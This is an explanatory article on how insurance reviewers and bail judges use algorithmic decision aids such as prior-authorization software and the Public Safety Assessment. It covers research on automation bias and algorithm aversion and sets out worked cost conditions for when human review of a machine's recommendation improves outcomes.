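# Algorithmic advice in health insurance claims and bail decisions: when and why people defer to a machine

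## How do algorithms take part in claims and bail decisions?

Health insurers and criminal courts in the United States make many quick decisions about individuals, and both now use software to help make them. Insurers decide whether to pay for a treatment, and judges decide whether an arrested person may go home until the trial. The software usually serves as a *decision aid*, giving a person a score, a recommendation or a summary before that person decides. When someone has to review or sign what the machine has prepared, there is a *human in the loop*. Whether that human adds anything depends partly on psychology, but also on practical matters, such as which cases a person reviews and what they see first in the file.

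The algorithms used in claims and bail decisions range from language models that summarize hospital records to tables of points that a clerk could add up by hand. In criminal justice, the simple kind dominates. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that most instruments use classical statistics. They found only one working system built on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

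### A request for nursing-home care

A hypothetical 79-year-old woman with a Medicare Advantage plan has had surgery for a broken hip. The hospital wants to send her to a nursing home for a few weeks of rehabilitation before she goes home. Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, while in Medicare Advantage it pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. The insurer therefore pays for every day she spends in the nursing home, which gives it a reason to check that she needs to be there.

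Insurers call that check *utilization review*. It can take place before, during or after care, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF. Review before care is called *prior authorization*, and the insurer may refuse to pay without it.

The hospital may use its own software to prepare the request it sends to the insurer. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that gather the evidence from a patient's record and fill in the insurer's forms. At the insurer, a program can extract the patient's details from the chart, match them to her membership record and compare the request with the coverage rules. If everything fits, the program may approve the request immediately, without anyone at the insurer reading it. Mello and colleagues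 favor this use because insurers approve most requests anyway and reviewers could spend the time on harder ones.

If something does not fit, the program sends the request to a clinician. UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna all say that AI never denies care, and in a narrow sense they may well be right. But the routing determines which requests could be denied, as Stacie Sutter argued in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Sutter is an executive at a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so she speaks for the side that wants to be paid, but insurers have described much the same design to their regulators. One said it built its model to approve requests or pass them on for ordinary human review, not to deny them. Under this design, reviewers see only requests that have already failed a test.

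Suppose the patient's request fails because her chart does not record how far she can walk. A reviewer opens the case and may find a machine-written summary in front of the chart. Mello and colleagues worry that such summaries give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. A summary can do this without recommending anything. If it omits that she lives alone, up two flights of stairs, a reviewer who reads only the summary will decide without knowing this.

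The reviewer may now approve the stay or move to deny it. In Medicare Advantage, software may not take that second step alone. Federal rules of 2023 and guidance of 2024, in KFF's account, bar plans from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health care professional must review any denial on grounds of medical necessity. (What such duties achieve in practice is a separate question, which comes later.)

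If the reviewer approves care, software can be used again during the stay to predict how long it will last. These programs, of which nH Predict is the best known, compare a patient with earlier patients and estimate how many days of care she will need. An estimate of 16 days does not automatically end payment on day 16, because someone at the insurer must still decide to stop paying. But the estimate puts a date in the file before anyone knows how her recovery will go.

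After a patient has received care, an insurer can deny claims in batches. Software compares each claim with a fixed rule, such as a list of the diagnoses that justify a certain test, and a person signs off on the mismatches in bulk, or nobody does. Cigna's PxDx system is the well-known example. This method suits small laboratory tests, which produce thousands of similar claims, better than long nursing-home stays. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk, without evaluating medical necessity individually. The settlement set up a fund for people whose claims the company had improperly denied. A lookup table is enough to deny claims this way, and KFF notes that the allegations did not necessarily involve AI.

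### What insurers told their regulators

The fullest count of these uses comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate their work. Sixteen states sent questions to the larger health insurers in October 2024, with answers due by late January 2025. Of the 93 companies covered in NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 78 (84%) used AI or machine learning for some purpose. Mello and colleagues give shares for specific uses from the same survey: 37% for prior authorization, 44% for claims adjudication (deciding whether and how much to pay on a bill) and 56% for utilization management, broadly defined.

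Those shares match the combined count of insurers that already had a system in production and those that expected one within a year, which is 34 of 93 for prior authorization and 41 of 93 for claims. Only 18 had a system in production for prior authorization, and 31 for claims. Yet in reply to a separate question about individual policies, 29 insurers reported AI in production for reviewing prior authorization requests for approval, which is hard to reconcile with 18. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), the regulators' own summary, gives another figure for prior authorization, 29 percent in production, apparently because it divides by only those insurers that named a stage of deployment. A reasonable reading is that between a fifth and a third of these companies were running AI in prior authorization at the start of 2025 and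 that many more planned to.

Of the 76 insurers selling individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, but only 9 to review them for denial, and only 4 of those 9 had such a system in production. Humphreys reports the same pattern for employer and student plans. This supports the insurers' claim about who denies requests, but a company that uses a machine only for approvals still uses the machine to determine which patients must persuade a human.

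NAIC also asked what share of each company's algorithms ran with no human intervention. Of 84 answers, 54 were zero, 21 were 5%, and two were 75%. These shares don't measure how many decisions were automated, because a single algorithm may approve thousands of requests. One irritated respondent reasonably asked whether the regulators meant "by count of decisions or by impact of decisions."

The regulators who ran the survey defined AI as models that learn from data, including ordinary regression. They excluded fixed scorecards and tables of points, so a simple rule for rejecting mismatched claims would probably not count. They also asked only about individual, employer and student policies, not Medicare Advantage, so the survey does not cover the plan of the woman with the broken hip.

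### An arrested defendant

In an invented bail case, the police have arrested a 22-year-old man for theft. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court hearing last year. A judge must decide what happens to him until his trial. The judge can release him on his promise to return, attach conditions such as regular reporting, set money bail that he must post to get out, or, if state law permits, detain him outright. He has not been convicted of the theft, and the legal purpose of bail is to bring him back to court and protect the public in the meantime. The stakes are high even in minor cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay the $7,500 bail a judge set in 2018.

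In many courts the judge receives a *pretrial risk assessment*, an estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released. A prominent one is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 past cases. *How the PSA Works*, published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the project that now helps courts use the PSA, lists its nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current offense is violent, whether another charge was pending at the arrest, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed hearings in the past two years, older missed hearings, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The factors do not include race, employment or housing.

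The PSA uses these facts to produce three scores, for missing court, for a new arrest and for a new violent arrest. Each fact earns points according to how strongly it was associated with that outcome in past cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the points appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. *PSA Scoring Grids*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), lists the points in what looks like one jurisdiction's version. The young man scores as follows on that grid.

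| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age under 23 | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |

A published conversion table then turns the totals for missing court and for a new arrest into scores from 1 to 6, where a lower score means a better chance of success. The total for violence becomes a flag, present or absent. The theft adds nothing to any of the totals, because the current charge counts only if it is violent, and then only toward the flag. APPR (2022) requires an automated system, rather than a court officer, to do this arithmetic in order to avoid human error. It also forbids merging the three scores into one.

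The PSA's scores are only predictions, and APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* stresses that the PSA recommends neither release nor detention. The recommendation comes from a second instrument, the Release Conditions Matrix, which local officials write. APPR's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* describes it as a grid with the scores for missing court and for new arrest along its two sides. Each cell holds a presumptive level of release, and a table lists the conditions for each level. Arizona and New Jersey both use the PSA, so the young man would get the same scores in either state with the same record. But one court might release him with a reminder of his next hearing and the other with an order to report every week, if local officials had filled in the cell differently. That difference is a matter of policy, which is easy to miss because software such as the *PSA Scoring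 App* computes the scores, applies the local matrix and prepares the court's report in a single step.

An older Kentucky tool shows the same split, and all of its point values are available. From March 2011 to July 2013, McKay reports, the state scored defendants on twelve yes-or-no questions, for a total of 0 to 24 points. A pending case counted for 7, more than twice as much as any other answer. The young man would have had 7 points for that, 2 for his missed hearing and 2 for his misdemeanor, for a total of 11, within the "moderate" band of 6 to 13. A history of drug abuse would have raised his score to 13. If he also could not verify his means of support, he would have had 14 and been "high risk." The judge learned only the band, so a defendant with 13 points looked the same as one with 6 but quite different from one with 14.

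At first Kentucky attached no advice to the bands. In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and it recommended nothing for those at high risk. The questions, points and bands stayed the same. But a judge who set money bail for a moderate-risk defendant was now overriding a recommendation, when before the law the same decision was at most a disagreement with a forecast. Figures on how often judges "override the algorithm" therefore mean little unless one knows whether the judges were shown a recommendation or only a risk band.

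The judge also knows things that the tool leaves out. APPR mentions the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence, ties to family and work, and the arguments of the prosecution and defense. The judge makes the final decision.

Firm national figures on how common these practices are in 2026 are hard to find. APPR, which promotes the PSA, lists four states that introduced it statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah), along with many counties and cities elsewhere. It reports hundreds of thousands of assessments a year, a plausible order of magnitude for four whole states. Kentucky replaced its twelve questions with the PSA, but California voters in November 2020 rejected a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment statewide. A court can also keep its tool but change its practice considerably by rewriting the matrix.

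### Following the machine and being moved by it

Both workflows end with a person who sees the machine's output and decides whether to follow it. The output may be right or wrong, so there are four possible cases.

| | Human follows | Human overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | Sound decision | Avoidable error; *algorithm aversion* if the person rejected advice that would have improved the decision |
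| **Machine wrong** | The error passes through; *automation bias* if available information showed that it was wrong | The human catches the error |

*Automation bias* means following a machine's advice despite available information that shows it to be wrong. It includes failing to act because the machine gave no warning. An example is the reviewer who doesn't open the chart and so never learns about the two flights of stairs that the summary omits. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite, rejecting advice that would have led to better decisions, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. Nobody can identify either one from a single case, because a judge who overrides a correct recommendation may have had a good reason that happened to mislead.

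The table is hard to fill in. If the judge jails the young man, no one will find out whether he would have come to court. A forecast of a 30% risk also can't be right or wrong about one person, whatever he then does. Whether a recommendation is right depends on one's view of how much risk justifies how much restraint, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that choosing such a threshold is a normative question that data cannot settle.

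*Deference* is a different idea again, and people constantly confuse it with agreement. To defer is to decide as the machine advises because it advises so, where one would otherwise have decided differently or checked further. Suppose that a reviewer agrees with the tool in 90 of 100 cases. That sounds like a rubber stamp. But suppose also that, working unaided on the same cases, she would have given the tool's answer in 85. Most of the agreement then has nothing to do with the tool: the cases were easy, or she and the tool rely on the same facts. What the advice changed, on balance, is

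90 − 85 = 5 cases in 100.

The difference of 5 cases is a net figure, since the advice may have pushed her both ways. It may have won her over in 5 cases and put her off in none. Or it may have won her over in 12 and, because she distrusts it, put her off in 7 where she would otherwise have given the same answer as the tool. The totals are the same either way. With these numbers, it could have won her over in anywhere from 5 to 15 cases. There is also a case for counting only the 15 cases where she would have disagreed, since she could be won over only in those. Even the smallest figure then means that the tool changed her mind in a third of them.

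Low agreement can be just as misleading, because a judge who often departs from the matrix may still be influenced by it. Suppose she departs from it in 40 of 100 cases but would have done so in 60 if she had never seen it. Seeing it then shifted a net 20 of her decisions toward the matrix, four times as many as for the reviewer.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask for a comparison between what humans decide alone and what they decide with the algorithm's advice. An insurer's or a court's ordinary records contain only the decisions made with advice. To learn what people would decide alone, someone has to withhold the advice in randomly chosen cases or have people commit to an answer before they see it. Even a perfect comparison of outcomes would miss some deference. A reviewer who would once have read the chart for ten minutes and denied the request, but now reads the summary and denies it, has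 also deferred, even though the decision is the same.

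## Why do people follow a machine's advice, and why do they reject it?

Automation bias takes two forms. The reviewer who never learned about the two flights of stairs made an *error of omission*, missing something because the tool did not flag it. A reviewer makes an *error of commission* by acting on the tool's wrong advice, for example by denying the woman with the broken hip a nursing-home stay because the summary states that she can walk 200 feet, when the chart shows she can't. Training that reduces one kind of error can leave the other as common as before.

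### The flight simulator experiments

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the founding experiment, in which she and her colleagues had 80 undergraduates use a simple flight simulator. The students followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and reset gauges that had drifted into a red zone. All of them had the map and gauges to go by, and half also had an automated aid that displayed a message when something needed doing. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

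Each student faced 100 events over eight short flights. The aid gave a correct prompt for 88 of them, displayed nothing for six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The table shows the average number of events students handled correctly. Some cells were calculated by subtraction from the averages Skitka reports.

| What the aid did | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
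| Displayed nothing (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| **All 100 events** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events for which it displayed nothing, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions, although the map or the gauges contradicted each one. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

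Yet the students with the aid did better overall. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. It failed on 12% of events. If it had failed on about 20% and the students had behaved the same way, the gain would have disappeared. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which brought the results to the industry, gave the error rates but not the overall result.

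The students estimated that the aid was about 81% reliable, when by Skitka's measure it was 94%. They followed its wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability, so merely warning people that a machine makes mistakes seems unlikely to protect them.

In a second experiment, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member watch the instruments made no difference to either kind of error. This is discouraging for anyone who expects a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed, though the second crew member was also doing multiplication problems. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference either, and neither did telling students that they must verify. But students who had learned beforehand about the two kinds of error, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary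 training. The lesson had no effect on errors of omission.

Professional pilots made the same mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would confirm a real fire, but virtually all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that a warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that pilots explaining their decisions also tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that never appeared. A person's claim to have checked is therefore weak evidence that they did.

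In the simulator, a gauge in the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who hesitated lost the chance to respond. Reviewers and judges may be in a hurry, but the chart and the court file remain available to them.

### Why following is easy

Checking a machine's advice takes effort, and when the machine is usually right, checking usually changes nothing. Skitka and her colleagues, quoted in Aviation Today, wrote that "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort." *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) supports this, using a simulator in which people supervise a space capsule's life-support system. An aid diagnoses faults, and the user can check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. In earlier studies with this kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis.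 Those who did had generally not checked it properly, and only a minority of the people who had checked everything made the mistake.

One of Skitka's results doesn't fit this explanation well. Students who had the aid reported putting in as much effort as those without it and were no better at following the target with the joystick, so if the aid saved them work, they didn't notice or use the spare effort to follow the target better.

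*Anchoring*, the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to the first number one sees, affects diligent people too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that jurors and professional judges both show it in experiments with written case descriptions. A reviewer who sees a predicted stay of 16 days may read the whole chart and still settle on 18, when she would have said 25 without the prediction. The experiments concern judgment in general rather than computed scores, so applying them to risk tools is an inference, though a natural one.

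The machine's answer can also change what a person looks for. People who already have a conclusion in mind tend to look for evidence that supports it and discount the rest, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. A long hospital record contains support for most conclusions. If the summary suggests that the patient is ready to go home, a reviewer will tend to treat the note that she walked to the bathroom as decisive and the note that a nurse held her arm as a detail. Manzey and colleagues list actively discounting contradictory information and failing to check as separate routes to errors of commission.

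In their third route, which they compare to "looking-but-not-seeing," people open the right reading but do not take it in. A log of the charts a reviewer opened would not reveal this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, finds this kind of complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the user's attention. Rare errors probably make it worse, because users seldom see the machine fail. In the studies that Manzey and colleagues cite, participants who had never seen the aid fail were the most likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them. In their own second experiment, a failure affected people more strongly than a run of good performance.

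Sharing the blame is the hardest mechanism to establish. People tend to work less hard in groups than alone, and Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that they treat a computer as one more member of the group. Her students' answers fit this idea: the more strongly a student felt that the aid allowed him to "off-load responsibility," the more wrong instructions he had followed, with a correlation of 0.66 among 39 students. But the students answered after the flights, and those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they did. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues, mainly about weapons, that an interface can become a "moral buffer" between a person and the harm she causes. The incentive is plainer still in a court or an insurance office, where someone who followed the tool can point to it if things go wrong, unlike someone who overrode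 it.

If shared blame leads people to defer, then making them answer for their decisions should reduce deference, but studies conflict on whether it does. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites cockpit research in which accountability reduced automation bias. But when Mosier and colleagues made professional pilots accountable, it had no significant effect. Pilots who felt more accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards in the data, and careful people may be more likely both to check and to feel responsible. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students picked out enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only when they were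 not held accountable. Accountability may help, but the one test here on working professionals gives no reason to rely on it.

### Why people reject good advice

Statistical algorithms forecast many things better than people do, yet forecasters who can choose often prefer a human's prediction. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced much of this preference to seeing the algorithm perform. In one task, participants used admissions data to predict how students would do in an MBA program. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

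This is a problem for any tool that estimates risk, because even an accurate one will visibly fail sometimes. If it correctly gives 100 defendants a 10% chance of missing court, about 10 of them will miss court. The judge who released them will hear about it, but she will not hear about the people she jailed who would have come back. She therefore sees many of the tool's errors that lead to release and almost none of those that lead to jail.

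In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019, *Algorithm appreciation*) found that laypeople gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This was true for estimates about a picture, forecasts of which songs would become popular, and predictions of romantic attraction. So people do not have a general distaste for advice from machines. But the preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than someone else's. Logg and colleagues also report that professionals who make forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

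Judges and clinical reviewers are experts with their own opinions, so this evidence suggests they should be hard to persuade. Judges do often override their tools, as a later section describes. Yet the airline pilots who shut down a working engine were experts too. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the research on automation bias with the research on aversion. Studies of automation bias have mostly used diagnostic tasks, such as judging whether an engine is on fire, in which the truth already exists and a person could in principle find it. Studies of aversion have mostly used forecasts, where every method is sometimes wrong. If that difference explains the conflicting results, bail belongs with the forecasts, while claims review involves both kinds of task, because whether a chart meets the coverage rules is a diagnostic question and how many days a patient will need is a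 forecast. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on which tasks researchers happened to choose. A proper test would give the same people both kinds.

People seem to resist algorithmic advice partly because they want some control over the decision. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) showed in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues interpret this work as showing that users knowingly give up some accuracy to have a say. A judge may therefore use a recommendation only if she can adjust it.

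Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates doubts about an algorithm's ability from a plain dislike of choosing one. Better evidence of accuracy could remove the doubts but would not change the dislike. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a worker may also override a risk score she trusts completely, because risk is only one of the things she has to consider.

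A few experiments have measured deference on criminal risk directly, by recording whether people change their answer after seeing the algorithm's. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants predicting reoffending changed their predictions in 7% of cases. In another, people who received algorithmic advice predicted better than those who did not, but still much worse than the algorithm alone, so they would have done better to follow it more. These experiments tested predictions rather than actual decisions. Logg and colleagues also found algorithms least persuasive when people already had an answer of their own, so the 7% may well understate how much a score influences someone who sees it before answering.

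### The screeners who saw the wrong scores

This leaves open whether trained people notice a machine's mistakes when doing their real jobs. Researchers could not ethically test this by giving false scores to staff at a child abuse hotline, but a computing fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caused staff to see wrong scores. The county was open about the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues studied what followed.

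When someone calls the hotline, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate, or *screen in*, the case. Since August 2016 the screener has also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool draws on the county's records of earlier welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioral health. One model estimates the probability that a child will be placed in care outside the home, and another the probability that someone will call about the child again. The tool converts each probability to a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees the highest score any child in the case received from either model. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" screen-in, but the screener may still close it with a supervisor's approval.

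The fault was in the database queries that supplied the tool. Some returned zero instead of a count or a yes, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the screener saw and what the screener did. Their data cover 11,802 cases from January 2015 to December 2017 in which the screener had a choice.

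The screeners used the tool but did not always follow it. They screened in about 45% of cases both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score called for a mandatory screen-in, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%. They screened in 66% of cases when the screen displayed the mandatory label, and 57% when the label was there only because of the fault.

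The screeners did even better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings suggest that the screeners were right. In that band, investigators accepted more than half of the cases with understated scores for services, compared with 15% of the others.

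Screeners showed less resistance to scores that were too high. They corrected for them only in the highest band, where they were less likely to screen in a case with an overstated score. Judges erred in a different direction in Maryland research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. They went along with sentencing recommendations that human error had made too low for violent offenses, and tended to discount those that error had made too high. People may examine a number more closely when following it could lead to the mistake they most fear.

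The hotline results are encouraging, but they are easy to overstate. Screeners still screened in more than half of the cases that the fault had wrongly labeled. Some of these families may have had a correct score of 17 and deserved a visit anyway, and nobody knows what the screeners would have done with no score at all. The model would not have given the wrong scores if it had had the right data, so the screeners were, in effect, catching calculation errors. The results don't show whether they could also catch a correctly computed score that was a bad forecast, which is probably harder.

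Screeners accepted cases that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a sign that screeners found the risk by other means. But if the displayed score made no difference to these cases, it is hard to see how it raised their screen-in rate from 58% to 71%. Perhaps introducing the tool led screeners to check the records more often, or perhaps there were too few cases with badly understated scores to show an effect.

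De-Arteaga and colleagues think two things helped the screeners notice the tool's mistakes. The screeners had the content of the call, as well as direct access to the administrative records the tool was misreading and time to look at them. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read raw records and reach a decision without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether screeners hired later would do as well.

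Access to contrary evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students had perfect gauges in front of them and still followed the aid. But the students had ten seconds and a joystick to manage, whereas a screener had to understand the family's situation to do her job, so she came across the contrary evidence without setting out to check the machine. An insurance reviewer who works from a summary and started after the software was introduced has neither advantage.

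The tool displayed only a score, without the facts behind it, which may also have helped. If it had listed those facts, a screener might have seen "earlier cases: 0" for a family she knew and reported the fault. Or, as De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest, she might have treated the list as the complete file and never opened the records.

### What raises and lowers deference

The evidence on workload is the most consistent. The review of complacency and De-Arteaga and colleagues both report that people rely on a machine more when they have several tasks, a complex task or little time. Most of this evidence comes from simulators, but the hotline evidence agrees with it, since the screeners there had time to look things up.

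Experience has a mixed effect on how people use a machine's advice. Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that wrong recommendations made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms at every level of experience, though the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. In one study of pilots, however, the experienced ones were more prone to errors of omission. Long practice may give people both the knowledge to reject a bad recommendation and the habit of waiting for the machine to alert them.

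Confidence lowers automation bias, according to research summarized in *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient safety trade magazine PSQH. But confident people also reject good advice, as Logg's professional forecasters apparently did, so it matters more whether their confidence is justified. The same article reports that people question a machine less once they believe it is right at least 70% of the time. The exact figure deserves little weight, but Skitka's students guessed that the machine was right 81% of the time, well above that threshold.

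It is less clear whether a recommendation has more influence than a plain statement of the facts. Manzey and colleagues describe a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. One aid reported where the ice was, and another also advised what to do. Compared with no aid, both improved decisions when they were right and worsened them when they were wrong, but the aid that gave advice did more harm. A study of military command decisions had the same result. In Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment, however, automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did. If the icing result holds in courts, a matrix that recommends detention would lead more judges into error than a risk score alone, but the evidence is too limited to assume that it does.

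Explaining a system's advice to its users has had disappointing results. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which very complicated explanations made people think a system less accurate, and others in which explanations misled them. Explanations of how Facebook selects posts helped users understand the system but not judge whether its output was correct. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that explanations help mainly when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and the user has a reason to look closely. By that standard, a point total from the Public Safety Assessment does fairly well, because anyone can check a missed hearing against the court record in a minute. A summary of a long hospital chart does badly, because finding what it omits requires reading the chart.

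## When is it better to follow the machine than to overrule it?

A reviewer who reverses a machine's decision often can't tell at the time whether she is correcting a mistake or making one, so deferring can be reasonable even if she is good at her job. Whether it is depends on how often the machine is wrong, how well she can tell its wrong answers from its right ones, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

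### A condition for useful review

Suppose an insurer's software recommends denials, and the insurer can accept them all or have a person review each one. Let *p* be the share of recommended denials that are wrong. The reviewer catches a share *h* of the wrong ones but wrongly reverses a share *f* of the right ones. A wrong denial causes a loss of *D*, a wrong approval causes a loss of *A*, and each review causes a loss of *c*, where losses include harm to the patient as well as money.

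In an average case, review removes a wrong denial with probability p × h, which saves D. It creates a wrong approval with probability (1 − p) × f, which costs A. Review is worth having when

p × h × D > (1 − p) × f × A + c.

In a hypothetical example, a machine recommends 1,000 denials and is wrong in 100 of them (p = 10%). A reviewer corrects 60 of those errors (h = 60%) but wrongly reverses 90 of the 900 correct denials (f = 10%). Total errors rise from 100 to 130, although she catches most of the machine's mistakes and reverses only a tenth of its correct decisions, because there are nine times as many correct decisions as wrong ones.

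But the two kinds of error are not equally bad. Leaving aside its cost, review is worthwhile if 60 × D is more than 90 × A, that is, if a wrong denial (D) is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrong approval (A). For the woman with the broken hip, a wrong denial could mean a fall on the stairs at home, while a wrong approval means that her insurer pays for some weeks of care she could have done without. Many people would put that ratio well above 1.5. If each review costs a twentieth as much as a wrong approval, the ratio has to exceed about 2.3 for review to be worthwhile.

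After the review, 850 denials remain, of which 40 are wrong. If a wrong denial were more than about 20 times as bad as a wrong approval, the insurer would do better to approve all of those claims too and stop using the software to recommend denials.

The same reviewer can improve the results of one tool and worsen those of a more accurate one. If only 2% of the denials were wrong, she would correct 12 and wrongly reverse 98. A wrong denial would then have to be more than eight times as bad as a wrong reversal for her review to do more good than harm.

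*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simpler version of the condition for software that reads financial documents. It gives every error the same cost L and finds that review is worthwhile only if q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the machine is right, r is the error rate that remains after review, and c is the cost of review. In the insurance example, q is 0.90 and r is 0.13, so even free review is not worthwhile, because q would have to be below 0.87. This agrees with the count of 100 errors without review and 130 with it. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field in a document, because the consequences of an error and the skill of reviewers vary by field.

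An insurer can also review only the doubtful denials. Suppose the software flags 200 denials as doubtful, of which 70 are wrong, and only 30 of the other 800 are wrong. The same reviewer, checking just those 200, would correct 42 errors and introduce 13 new ones.

| | Accept all | Review all 1,000 | Review the doubtful 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 100 | 40 | 58 |
| Wrong approvals | 0 | 90 | 13 |
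| **Total errors** | **100** | **130** | **71** |

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study from environmental AI, applies this idea to a limited review budget. Its rule sends the reviewer the cases where review is expected to help most, and stops when more review isn't expected to help. The rule accounts for the reviewer's own errors and can weight false alarms and misses differently. It assumes the machine's stated probabilities are accurate. If the machine assigns high probabilities to wrong answers, its worst errors will be among the 800 cases that nobody reads.

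Both h and f can also vary for the same person. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who becomes more likely to follow advice as she sees it more often, and less likely as it labels more defendants high risk or as she sees it make more errors. These assumptions come from psychology, not from measurements of judges. If they are roughly right, judges will override a tool more when it recommends detention more often, and this will raise both h and f.

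### Release, detention and who sets the costs

The same condition applies to bail, with its terms redefined. Among defendants whom the tool recommends detaining, p is the share who would have come to court and committed no crime. The judge releases a share h of these defendants and a share f of the rest of that group. D is now the harm of jailing someone needlessly, and A is the harm of releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime. A court has a harder time estimating these values, because it never learns what a jailed defendant would have done.

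The costs also determine what the tool should recommend in the first place. If a defendant has a probability r of failing on release, releasing him has an expected cost of r × A, and jailing him has an expected cost of (1 − r) × D. Jail is the cheaper choice only when

r > D / (A + D).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If jailing someone needlessly is three times as bad as a failed release, it is 75%. A local matrix that recommended detention at a risk of 30% would imply that a needless detention is less than half as bad as a failed release, whether or not the officials who wrote it ever discussed the matter. (This leaves out reminders and supervision, which are often better than either, and it treats a missed hearing and a violent crime as the same failure.)

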